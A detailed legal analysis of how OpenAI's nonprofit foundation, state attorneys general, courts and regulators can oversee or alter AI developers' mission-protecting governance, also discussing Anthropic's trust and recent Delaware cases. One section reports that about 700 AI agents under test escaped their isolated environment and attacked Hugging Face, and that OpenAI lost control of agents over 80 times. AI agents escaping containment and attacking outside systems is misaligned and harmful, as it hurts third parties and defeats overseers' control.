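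California's law also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets there. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, relied on that law when it urged California's attorney general to keep OpenAI's assets permanently in charitable use. According to the *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, California regulators set a precedent in the 1990s, when they required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to put the full value of their charitable assets into new, independent foundations.

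An attorney general can investigate a charity, negotiate conditions in exchange for not opposing a transaction, and sue. The possibility of a lawsuit gives the attorney general leverage in negotiations, because investors are wary of a structure that a court might undo.

Charity law gives the attorneys general authority over the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal advocates and AI policy groups, pointed out in a letter to both officials that the attorneys general could protect the mission only as far as the nonprofit could. Only significant stockholders can enforce a PBC's public purpose, and the coalition knew of no reported case in which any had done so. So if the Foundation gives up a right over OpenAI Group, the attorneys general lose their say in how that right is used.

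### How OpenAI came to keep nonprofit control

From 2019 the nonprofit ran OpenAI's business, a limited liability company, through a management company that it wholly owned. The business's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to change its structure. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run and controlled the business. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the PBC without controlling it, and would have hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

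Two groups of critics wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025. One, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, wanted California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. It said that control over how AGI is developed was so important to this purpose that the board would breach its duties by giving up that control. If the letter is right, a larger payment to the nonprofit would not have solved the problem.

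On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. A few days later Not For Private Gain warned that control might mean little, because even directors chosen by the nonprofit would have a PBC director's usual duty to balance interests. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favoured profit, but their replacements would have the same duty. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the April petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

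The officials spent the next five months on the details. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California on 27 October, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations".

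The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the mission but much better than the original plan. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, up from the $30 billion the press had reported in January, partly because OpenAI's valuation had risen. The nonprofit lost its right to profits above the cap, apart from a warrant (a right to receive more shares later) whose value OpenAI did not disclose. It also lost the right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. But on safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must now consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This answered much of the coalition's objection from May, but only for those questions.

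### What OpenAI Class N lets the Foundation do

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives the Foundation, as holder of OpenAI's Class N shares, the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Unlike the right held by Anthropic's trust, this power covers the whole board, so adding seats wouldn't weaken the Foundation's control.

The Foundation can also remove directors, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure* it can do so at any time. But the memorandum does not call this power "sole". According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter also lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

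Stockholders would find this removal procedure hard to use against the Foundation. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the stock, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders need about 90% of the remaining votes. Not For Private Gain later estimated that new investment might have cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. Even then, stockholders could remove only three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements, so united investors could show their displeasure but not take over the board.

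The Foundation must also approve certain acts in writing before OpenAI Group can carry them out. The table compares these acts with those the Foundation must report to California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents.

| Act by OpenAI Group | Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the mission in its charter | Required | Required |
| Changing anything else in the charter's public benefit article | Required | Not listed |
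| Amending its corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Selling material assets | Required | Only if control of the company changes |
| A "Deemed Liquidation Event" | Required | Only if control of the company changes |
| Issuing more OpenAI Class N | Required | Only if it changes control or reduces the class's rights |
| Creating other stock that votes on directors | Required, with an exception for Class B | Only if it changes control or reduces OpenAI Class N's rights |
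| Amending the charter to the particular harm of OpenAI Class N | Required | Required if the harm is material |
| Amending the bylaws to the same effect | Required | Not listed |
| Moving its headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |

Charters normally use "Deemed Liquidation Event" for a merger or sale in which the existing stockholders lose control. The memorandum leaves the exact definition to other documents.

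### Amendments that harm the Foundation

The broadest of these approval rights covers any change to the charter or bylaws that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of OpenAI's Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". It goes further than Delaware's default class vote, which does not cover bylaw changes or, as the Warner case showed, a merger that replaces a class of stock.

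The wording on mergers could still cause a dispute because it omits "consolidation", the word the court relied on in the Avatex case. The Foundation could reply that "or otherwise" is broad enough, and it would probably win. The Foundation also has the right to approve a Deemed Liquidation Event, but definitions of that term often exclude mergers that leave the same stockholders owning the company, such as a merger between OpenAI Group and its own new subsidiary.

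The word "disproportionately" leaves a larger gap, because this clause gives the Foundation no say over a change that harms all classes alike. For instance, if an amendment made it harder for every stockholder to inspect the company's records, OpenAI Group could argue that the amendment treated everyone equally, even though a guardian needs those records more than an investor does. The harm must also affect the Foundation as the holder of OpenAI Class N, so an amendment that only lowered the value of its ordinary shares or made its charitable work harder would not count.

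The clause also doesn't apply to contracts, so OpenAI Group could promise a business partner a say over its research without amending the charter or bylaws. The memorandum doesn't specify who decides whether a change is disproportionate. OpenAI Group would make the first judgment, and if the Foundation disagreed, it would have to sue a company most of whose directors sit on the Foundation's board.

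### The Foundation can give its power away

Whoever may refuse a change may also agree to it. The memorandum puts the decision to give up OpenAI Class N in the hands of the Foundation's board, and most of the approval rights above last only while the Foundation holds that stock. To take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, OpenAI would probably have to go through these steps:

1. OpenAI Group's board proposes a charter amendment.
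2. The Foundation notifies the attorneys general of California and Delaware at least 21 days before it consents.
3. The Foundation's board consents in writing.
4. The holders of a majority of OpenAI Group's voting stock approve the amendment, and the company files it.

All nine voting members of OpenAI Group's board also sit on the Foundation's board. Unless the Foundation's own rules are stricter, Delaware law lets a majority of its directors form a quorum and a majority of those present decide. The Foundation has eleven directors, so if only six attended, four could carry a vote.

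The directors' legal duties are the main restraint on giving up control. The directors owe loyalty and care to the Foundation, its mission and the public, so they would need to explain how doing so serves the mission. They might argue that the company could raise money more cheaply without the Foundation's control, and that the Foundation could spend the proceeds on medicine or AI safety research. OpenAI's 2024 plan had already described a nonprofit that did charitable work and no longer controlled the company.

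The Foundation could also surrender the stock without amending the charter. The memorandum's list of acts that require notice doesn't mention surrender. The list does include a "change of control", which would cover a surrender in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but the memorandum doesn't define the term.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards know the business better than outsiders would, but they also have to supervise themselves.

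Not For Private Gain also noted that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint them does little for the mission and mostly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The coalition found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth, because its warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would favour speed over caution.

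On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on its board. The memorandum's one-year deadline was about six weeks away. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a widely used method for training models with human feedback, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would join the safety committee and attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

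The memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP (nonprofit) director". Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to leave OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's own account also spoke of a director who would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. But Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on both boards, and even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it complains that two out of eleven is the bare minimum.

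Christiano will probably be an active member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His vote will probably count for more on the safety committee than on the full board, where the nine shared directors can outvote him and Kolter.

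### What an attorney general can do about a change

The 21-day period starts only when California's attorney general has received all the material facts. The attorney general can request more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, with no set number of days. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group managers must be available every quarter. Delaware's terms are nearly the same, but only California gets notice of a move out of California.

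The memorandum does not require the attorney general's approval for a change. An attorney general who objects can negotiate or ask a court for an injunction to stop the Foundation from consenting. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum, and the attorney general kept all other legal rights, including those under charity law. A judge would probably consider whether the directors had honoured their duties and the agreement, not whether the attorney general would have made a better decision. Three weeks is enough time to file such a case but not to resolve it, so the first ruling, on whether to block the change temporarily, could matter most.

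The commitments have no expiry date, and neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The memorandum has no amendment procedure, but under ordinary contract law the parties could change it by agreement. Nothing in it requires them to consult the public, get a judge's approval or announce the new terms. OpenAI would need both states' agreement to relax a commitment that it made to each. Attorneys general are elected, and a future one may agree to something that Bonta or Jennings would have refused.

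The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation. OpenAI Group isn't itself a party, although many of the promises concern what it will do. If the company failed to publish a report, for example, California would have to pursue the Foundation for breaking the agreement. The Foundation could then use its powers over the company, if its directors were willing.

California's promise not to oppose the restructuring also depended on the information OpenAI had supplied, and would not hold if OpenAI had left out material facts. An attorney general who discovered such an omission could therefore challenge the restructuring itself, though a court might hesitate to undo it years later.

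### Which protections are in the charter and which in contracts

The safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. This appears to be the Foundation's most direct power over the company, but it rests on a contract and a board resolution rather than on the charter, which contains the right to appoint directors.

| Protection | Where it is | Who can change it |
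|---|---|---|
| Foundation's right to appoint directors | OpenAI Group's charter | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent |
| Rule that safety decisions consider only the mission | OpenAI Group's charter | The same |
| Safety committee's right to approve company actions | Contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | The Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| Safety committee's authority inside the Foundation | Resolution of the Foundation's board, September 2024 | The Foundation's board |
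| Foundation's access to staff, research and models | Support and Services Agreement | The Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| Annual report, second director and regular meetings | Memorandum with California | California's attorney general and the Foundation |

The Foundation and OpenAI Group must promptly give California their contract on the committee's approval right and any material amendment to it. The attorney general might not learn of an amendment until the two have signed it. Reducing the committee's own authority requires advance notice, so the Foundation could not use the contract to avoid that rule entirely. But narrowing the contract's definition of "safety and security" might shrink the approval right without formally changing the committee's authority.

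Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution is public. The memorandum describes the approval right as "effective" and "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Outsiders can't check that practice, so they can't tell whether the committee must approve an internal test, a new training method or a military contract. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant part of the contract.

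The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions is much more secure. Not For Private Gain reports that it is in the charter's public benefit article, which OpenAI Group can't amend without the Foundation's approval. But the rule limits what directors may consider and doesn't require them to refer a decision to the committee.

OpenAI also agreed to keep publishing the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. Not For Private Gain considered the agreement an important concession but said the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the certificate.

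### The first year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five, the only ones that outsiders could confirm were fully met. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", one partly met and one uncertain. The last two, the second director and the annual report, were not yet due.

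There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had held up others by requesting more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee.

The three poor ratings concerned safety decisions, resources for the Foundation and the independence of directors. On resources, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee OpenAI Group, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The coalition read this as neglect of the Foundation's oversight role. That reading may be too harsh, since Taylor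 was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. But part-time directors without staff would struggle to supervise a company of OpenAI's size.

The poor rating on safety decisions followed an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee before the attack. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development as well as release, so these tests were within its remit. The attack raises doubts about whether the committee receives warnings in time to act on them. It doesn't prove that directors put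 profit ahead of the mission, since people who care only about safety can also misjudge a risk.

OpenAI says its structure has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It also said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and this could answer some of these questions. It had not published the first by early September 2026, though the first year after the restructuring did not end until late October. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover what the committee knew before the attack, what staff it has, and how directors handle conflicts between their two roles. The memorandum requires none of this detail, so OpenAI could comply with a much less informative report.

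At the end of September, without waiting for the report, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the attack. On 16 November it sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. It also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

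The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. California can therefore act against OpenAI Group directly when it believes the company has broken those laws, whatever the Foundation does. Such a case can't easily stop the Foundation from giving up OpenAI Class N, because a change in control is not in itself a nuisance or a deception. Still, the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and a settlement could add new oversight terms. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

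### The planned listing and a possible request to renegotiate

OpenAI was still preparing to list its stock in late October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). In August its finance chief had told employees that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing doesn't by itself remove any of the Foundation's rights. But companies often rewrite their charters before listing, as Anthropic did, and new investors may want a vote on directors. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to give them that vote. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that OpenAI Class N and the safety committee's contract would survive the listing, and asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives for it.

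Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, expects investors may object to the structure. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreements if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are little more constrained than the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Anthropic's investors, by contrast, could use the failsafe to remove the guardian of its mission, at least before the company lists.

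This prediction is plausible because OpenAI has a strong financial motive and needs only the Foundation and the officials to agree. But the strong demand for Anthropic's stock suggests that investors may accept a guardian if they want the shares enough. OpenAI would also be asking California to agree while the state is suing it. Bonta could refuse, or he could loosen the terms on control in exchange for stricter safety terms as part of a settlement.

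The public might not hear of such a request during negotiations, because the agreements don't require anyone to announce it. OpenAI's registration statement would have to describe the Foundation's rights to investors, and comparing it with the October 2025 memorandum would show which rights had changed.

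## What courts, securities regulators and merger reviewers can examine

The attorneys general who supervise the OpenAI Foundation have no clear role at Anthropic, and even at OpenAI they must go to court to stop a change. Courts can block or undo a change to a guardian's powers at either company, but only if someone with a legal right to sue asks them to. Securities regulators mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. Competition and foreign-investment officials can stop a deal, but most changes to a guardian don't involve one.

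### Lawsuits over the required votes

The simplest legal challenge is that the company failed to obtain a required approval. A charter binds a company much as a contract does. If the board and the other stockholders cut a guardian's rights without a required class vote, the guardian can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to declare the amendment invalid, without having to prove that anyone acted unfairly. Delaware law also lets any stockholder or director ask the court to decide who validly holds a board seat, and the court usually handles these cases quickly.

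Such a claim can succeed only if someone has broken a rule. If stockholders dismantled Anthropic's trust by the vote its agreement requires, the trustees would have no claim of this kind.

### Charter changes that favour a controlling stockholder

A change can follow every voting rule and still breach a fiduciary duty. The usual complaint is that a controlling stockholder used its power to gain something at the other stockholders' expense. Anyone who held stock at the time of the change can normally bring this claim, and the court may apply the strict entire fairness test.

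Delaware made fairness review easier to avoid in 2025, when it amended section 144 of its corporate law. Before then, a deal with a controlling stockholder needed approval from disinterested directors and also from a majority of the disinterested stockholders to avoid that review. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains that either approval is now enough for this protection, known as a safe harbor, except in a deal that takes a company private.

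The amendments also define a controlling stockholder. According to Legal 500's *Delaware’s New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026), a stockholder qualifies by holding a majority of the voting power, by having the right to cause the election of a majority of the board, or by holding at least a third of the votes along with certain other powers over the company.

The Court of Chancery applied the definition in October 2026 in a case about R1 RCM. An investor with 29.4% of the company's stock had a contractual right to nominate most of its directors, and the company had promised to make reasonable efforts to get them elected. The investor argued that it could not guarantee their election and had not used the right to influence the deal in dispute. The court held that the investor was a controlling stockholder because having the right was enough. It described the three definitions as "toggle switches",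 so meeting any one of them establishes control without further proof.

On this reasoning, Anthropic's trust is probably a controlling stockholder, even though its share has no economic value. It elects four of the seven directors itself, a stronger right than the investor had at R1 RCM. Filling one of those four seats requires an extra approval, but the court rejected the argument that ordinary limits on whom the investor could nominate meant it lacked control. The OpenAI Foundation is an even clearer case because it appoints OpenAI Group's whole board. Founder LLC, with 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, probably qualifies too.

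If a court treated a guardian as a controlling stockholder, the guardian would owe fiduciary duties to the company and its other stockholders. Investors might then argue that trustees who put the mission first had breached those duties. That argument would be easier to make if the trust had gained something for itself, such as a payment for giving up its share. R1 RCM's investor was buying the company and so stood on both sides of the deal, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company. Courts have not settled how these duties apply to a guardian with no money at stake.

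### The Cloudflare injunction

Cloudflare shows that the safe harbor has limits. Its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, controlled the company through shares with ten votes each, but they were selling stock and the company was issuing more. National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* reports that their voting power fell from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2026, and at that pace they would have lost their majority by December.

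Under Cloudflare's plan, the founders would have swapped each ten-vote share for an ordinary share and a nine-vote preferred share with almost no economic value. The company would then have given every stockholder new non-voting shares. The founders could then have sold much of their economic stake while keeping most of their votes. The plaintiffs' expert valued this freedom to sell at more than $4 billion.

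A committee of three directors, advised by its own lawyers and bankers, approved the plan after 18 meetings. The founders' votes then guaranteed it would pass, although at most 17.7% of the voting power held by other stockholders supported the parts put to a vote. Stockholders sued, and on 16 October 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster temporarily blocked the plan.

Laster agreed with the company on most questions about the new statute. Two committee members had social ties to Prince, and one had stayed at his homes and attended his wedding, but Laster upheld the board's finding that both were disinterested. The company lost because the safe harbor also requires the committee to act in good faith and without gross negligence. Laster found a reasonable probability that the members had not acted in good faith, that is, that they did not believe they were choosing what was best for the company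 and its stockholders.

The evidence came largely from the committee's own records. The committee's banker wrote in notes of a need to "figure out the narrative". Once Prince said he loved one structure, the committee pursued no other. Members discussed the plan in self-deleting messages on the app Signal, even after a warning that a lawsuit was likely. One member told Prince over dinner in Lisbon, without the committee's permission, that the committee would get to where the founders wanted. Outsiders would have learned little of this from the company's public filings.

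The ruling may change on appeal. In November, according to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026), the Court of Chancery certified an appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. The appeal concerns whether the older test of good faith still applies and whether a court should judge the committee as a group or each director separately. Until the Supreme Court rules, companies can't be sure how much a well-documented committee process protects them.

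The ruling also contrasts with *Maffei*, the Tripadvisor case. Morris James (2026) explains that, on the facts alleged, Tripadvisor's move to Nevada gave the controlling stockholder no "material, non-ratable benefit", meaning a significant gain that he did not share proportionally with other stockholders. Being able to sell billions of dollars' worth of stock while keeping control is a much more concrete benefit than protection from future lawsuits.

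### The challenge to Meta's new shares

Meta announced a similar plan on 21 October 2026, five days after the Cloudflare ruling. It would give stockholders one non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes. According to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*, he could sell up to half his stake over time and keep his voting control. Meta said it needed the new shares to raise money for AI without diluting that control.

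Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, counts ten lawsuits over Meta's Class C shares. The lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, and the Danish pension company PFA. They claim that directors gave in to pressure from Zuckerberg. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares while the case is pending, and trial begins on 19 April 2027. The charter change creating the shares could still take effect in January, so a charter may authorise stock that the company cannot yet issue.

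The plaintiffs obtained this delay without a ruling. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that a planned $60 billion stock sale is unlikely to start until the Class C shares trade. In 2017 Meta dropped a similar plan shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The Legal 500's columnist expects Meta to do better than Cloudflare because Zuckerberg's votes are already in the charter. That seems plausible, since Zuckerberg was not about to lose his majority, but it doesn't rebut the claim that he would receive a benefit other stockholders would not.

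Neither case involves a guardian. If an amendment removed Anthropic's trust and let the founders choose the whole board, a stockholder could argue that the founders had gained control at everyone else's expense. But if removing a guardian raised the value of every share equally, no one would receive a special benefit that a stockholder could challenge, and a court would normally defer to the board. Fiduciary review is therefore weakest when all the stockholders profit from abandoning the mission, which is what a guardian is supposed to prevent.

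### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

People outside the company usually can't sue its directors for neglecting society's interests. In 2024 Laster dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should consider the harm its products did to the wider economy, and therefore to stockholders' investments in other companies. ABC News' *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company* reports that he found directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular corporation.

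Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have wider duties, but Delaware lets only stockholders enforce them. Under section 367 of the state's corporate law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares when they sue. For companies listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to start. At the offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so a few wealthy people could qualify by pooling their shares. OpenAI Group is not yet listed, so plaintiffs there still need 2%.

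Winning would be much harder. The law protects a director's decision about how to balance profit, the interests of affected people and the public benefit if the decision was informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A plaintiff might win if the directors never considered the public benefit, but would probably lose if the only complaint was that they gave it too little weight.

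Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must also show why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to bring the claim. In *Ayers v. Foley* (June 2026), a case about pay, the Court of Chancery applied the 2025 amendments' stronger presumption that directors are independent to that question. A&O Shearman (2026) reports that the court dismissed only some of the claims, so the presumption makes these suits harder but doesn't rule them out.

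It is unsettled whether stockholders could use section 367 to stop a company from giving up PBC status. They could argue that directors must balance the three interests when deciding whether to propose the amendment. But the statute expressly allows a company to give up PBC status, and the balancing duty ends once the amendment takes effect. Stockholders making this argument would need to ask for an injunction before the vote.

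### What *Musk v. Altman* shows about private enforcement

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known attempt by a private person to hold an AI developer to its founding promises. Musk helped found and fund the nonprofit, which gave him a stronger argument for standing to sue than a member of the public would have. Ordinary donors usually can't enforce a charity's purpose, because state law leaves that mainly to the attorney general, and the exceptions are disputed.

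The case did not stop OpenAI's restructuring. In March 2025 the federal judge refused to block the change while the case was pending, and OpenAI completed it in October, before the trial in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general were still in force in September 2026, so the lawsuit had not undone the new structure. A plaintiff who can't get an early injunction may find that the change is already complete by the time of the trial.

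Without testimony from the trial, the public probably would not know that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for two models to be delayed. Not For Private Gain relied on that testimony in its review of the company. But few people could afford such a case or show the personal connection Musk had, and Musk also owned a competing AI company. Private enforcement may therefore depend on people whose reasons for suing have little to do with the mission.

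### Who may sue over Anthropic's trust

The company or a group of long-term stockholders has the right to enforce the trust that Morley and colleagues described in 2023. If either did so, the court would ask whether the trustees had followed the trust agreement. It could order them to comply, and might remove a trustee for a serious breach, but it would not normally replace their judgment with its own. Besides its voting trustees, the trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose main job is to ensure that Delaware's courts and law apply.

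The company's right to sue the trustees is of limited use because the board normally decides whether the company goes to court, and the trustees elect most of the board. Directors whom the trustees elected would be reluctant to sue them, whether for being too strict with the company or too lenient.

Long-term stockholders are more likely to use the right to sue. Morley and colleagues say stockholders qualify by holding a certain percentage of the company's equity, not its votes, for a sufficient period. If that is still the requirement, Amazon and Google might qualify even though their stock is mainly non-voting, and they could then sue trustees they can't vote against. The required percentage and holding period were not public in 2023.

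The trustees can probably sue too. Under ordinary trust law, a trustee can ask a court to stop a fellow trustee's breach or to interpret an unclear term. If stockholders claimed to have used the failsafe, for example, the trustees could ask the court to check whether the vote had reached the required supermajority. They would have a good claim if the vote had fallen short, but not if they merely thought the stockholders' decision was a mistake.

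It is unsettled whether an attorney general could intervene. Attorneys general traditionally enforce charitable trusts, so one would probably have to persuade a court that this trust is charitable in substance. Its purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, supports that argument, but the arguments against it look stronger. The lawyers who drafted the trust relied on Delaware's statute for purpose trusts, which covers trusts that are not charities. They also wrote that the trustees must ensure the company combines its mission with the pursuit of profit, which would be an unusual duty for a charity.

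Attorneys general also have powers that don't depend on trust law. If stockholders secretly took control of Anthropic's trust and the company then told customers that an independent trust protected the public, a state could sue for deception under its consumer laws. The lawsuit might bring penalties and a correction, but it wouldn't necessarily restore the trust's power.

### What the SEC can require

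The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines whether a company has told investors what they need to know. It starts reviewing a new listing when the company files a registration statement. When Anthropic announced its first confidential draft, it said it would have the option to go public once the SEC completed its review. SEC staff can send comments and delay approval until the company answers them, but they don't judge whether the governance structure is good for investors or the public.

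Anthropic added Class F to its drafts during the SEC's review and kept it. The company did cut promotional language, according to The Legal 500, including a claim to the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history. The columnist attributed these cuts to SEC comments before the comment letters were public, so that explanation is an informed guess.

After a listing, the company must send stockholders a proxy statement before they vote on a charter amendment. If a few holders have enough votes to approve it by written consent, SEC rules generally require the company to send the other voting stockholders an information statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect. At Anthropic, this notice would give the public some warning even if the founders could supply every necessary vote. The company must also report most charter and bylaw changes within four business days of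 making them.

A change to the trust agreement might be less visible. The company would probably have to report the change promptly if it was a party to the agreement, or if the change shifted control of the company or materially altered stockholders' rights. A smaller change, such as a new rule for choosing trustees, might not appear until the next annual filing, if at all.

The SEC can sue a company that misleads investors, and so can investors who lose money as a result. Neither can cancel an amendment just because it weakens the mission. A company that honestly reported that its stockholders had abolished the guardian would satisfy the disclosure rules.

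### Nasdaq's limits on new voting stock

Nasdaq's voting-rights rule prohibits a listed company from disproportionately reducing the votes of its public stockholders by issuing new stock or by other means, such as giving existing stock extra votes. Nasdaq can start a review itself and may look at a proposal before the company adopts it. Its main sanction is to remove the stock from the exchange, which would be severe enough to deter most companies.

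The rule on unequal voting rights generally accepts those that existed when the company listed, as Anthropic's Class F did. If Anthropic had created the same share a year after listing, it would have taken more than half of the general vote from public investors and probably broken the rule. The rule would do little for Anthropic's trust, because it protects holders of publicly traded stock and Class T is not publicly traded.

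Nasdaq also exempts "controlled companies" from some of its governance requirements. A company qualifies if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. It then doesn't need a majority-independent board or independent pay and nominating committees, though it still needs an independent audit committee. This exemption lets Daniela Amodei sit on Anthropic's nominating committee.

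Reuters' report, carried by KSL, attributes Anthropic's status as a controlled company to the trust's power over the board, while The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' share. If the trust lost its stock, Anthropic would have to start meeting the requirements that controlled companies are exempt from, unless the founders' share alone is enough to keep the exemption.

### Why merger and foreign-investment reviewers usually have no role

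Merger review requires an acquisition. In the United States, buyers must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before many acquisitions of voting stock or assets worth more than about $134 million, and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can also investigate smaller deals. They examine whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, and can ask a court to block it if they think so.

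The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews the national security risks of deals that give a foreign person control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology. Companies often notify CFIUS of a deal, but it can start a review on its own. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell.

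When stockholders amend a charter or trust agreement, their powers may change, but usually nobody buys anything and the same people still own the company. Merger reviewers therefore have no loss of competition to measure and no foreign buyer to investigate. A merger between a company and its own new subsidiary could eliminate a guardian's share, but it is normally exempt from notification for the same reason.

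Competition agencies and CFIUS can still review some changes. Founders who receive new voting stock may have to notify the competition agencies, because an individual can count as a buyer. If the trust's share passed to Amazon or Google, the agencies would have good reason to examine who chose Anthropic's directors, even if the share was worth very little. CFIUS can also review a change in an existing foreign investor's rights, for instance if an amendment gave a foreign government's investment fund a board seat.

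Foreign regulators may define a merger more broadly, as the UK's competition authority did in the Inflection case, but they too examine harm to competition, not the company's mission.

### What the AI laws require

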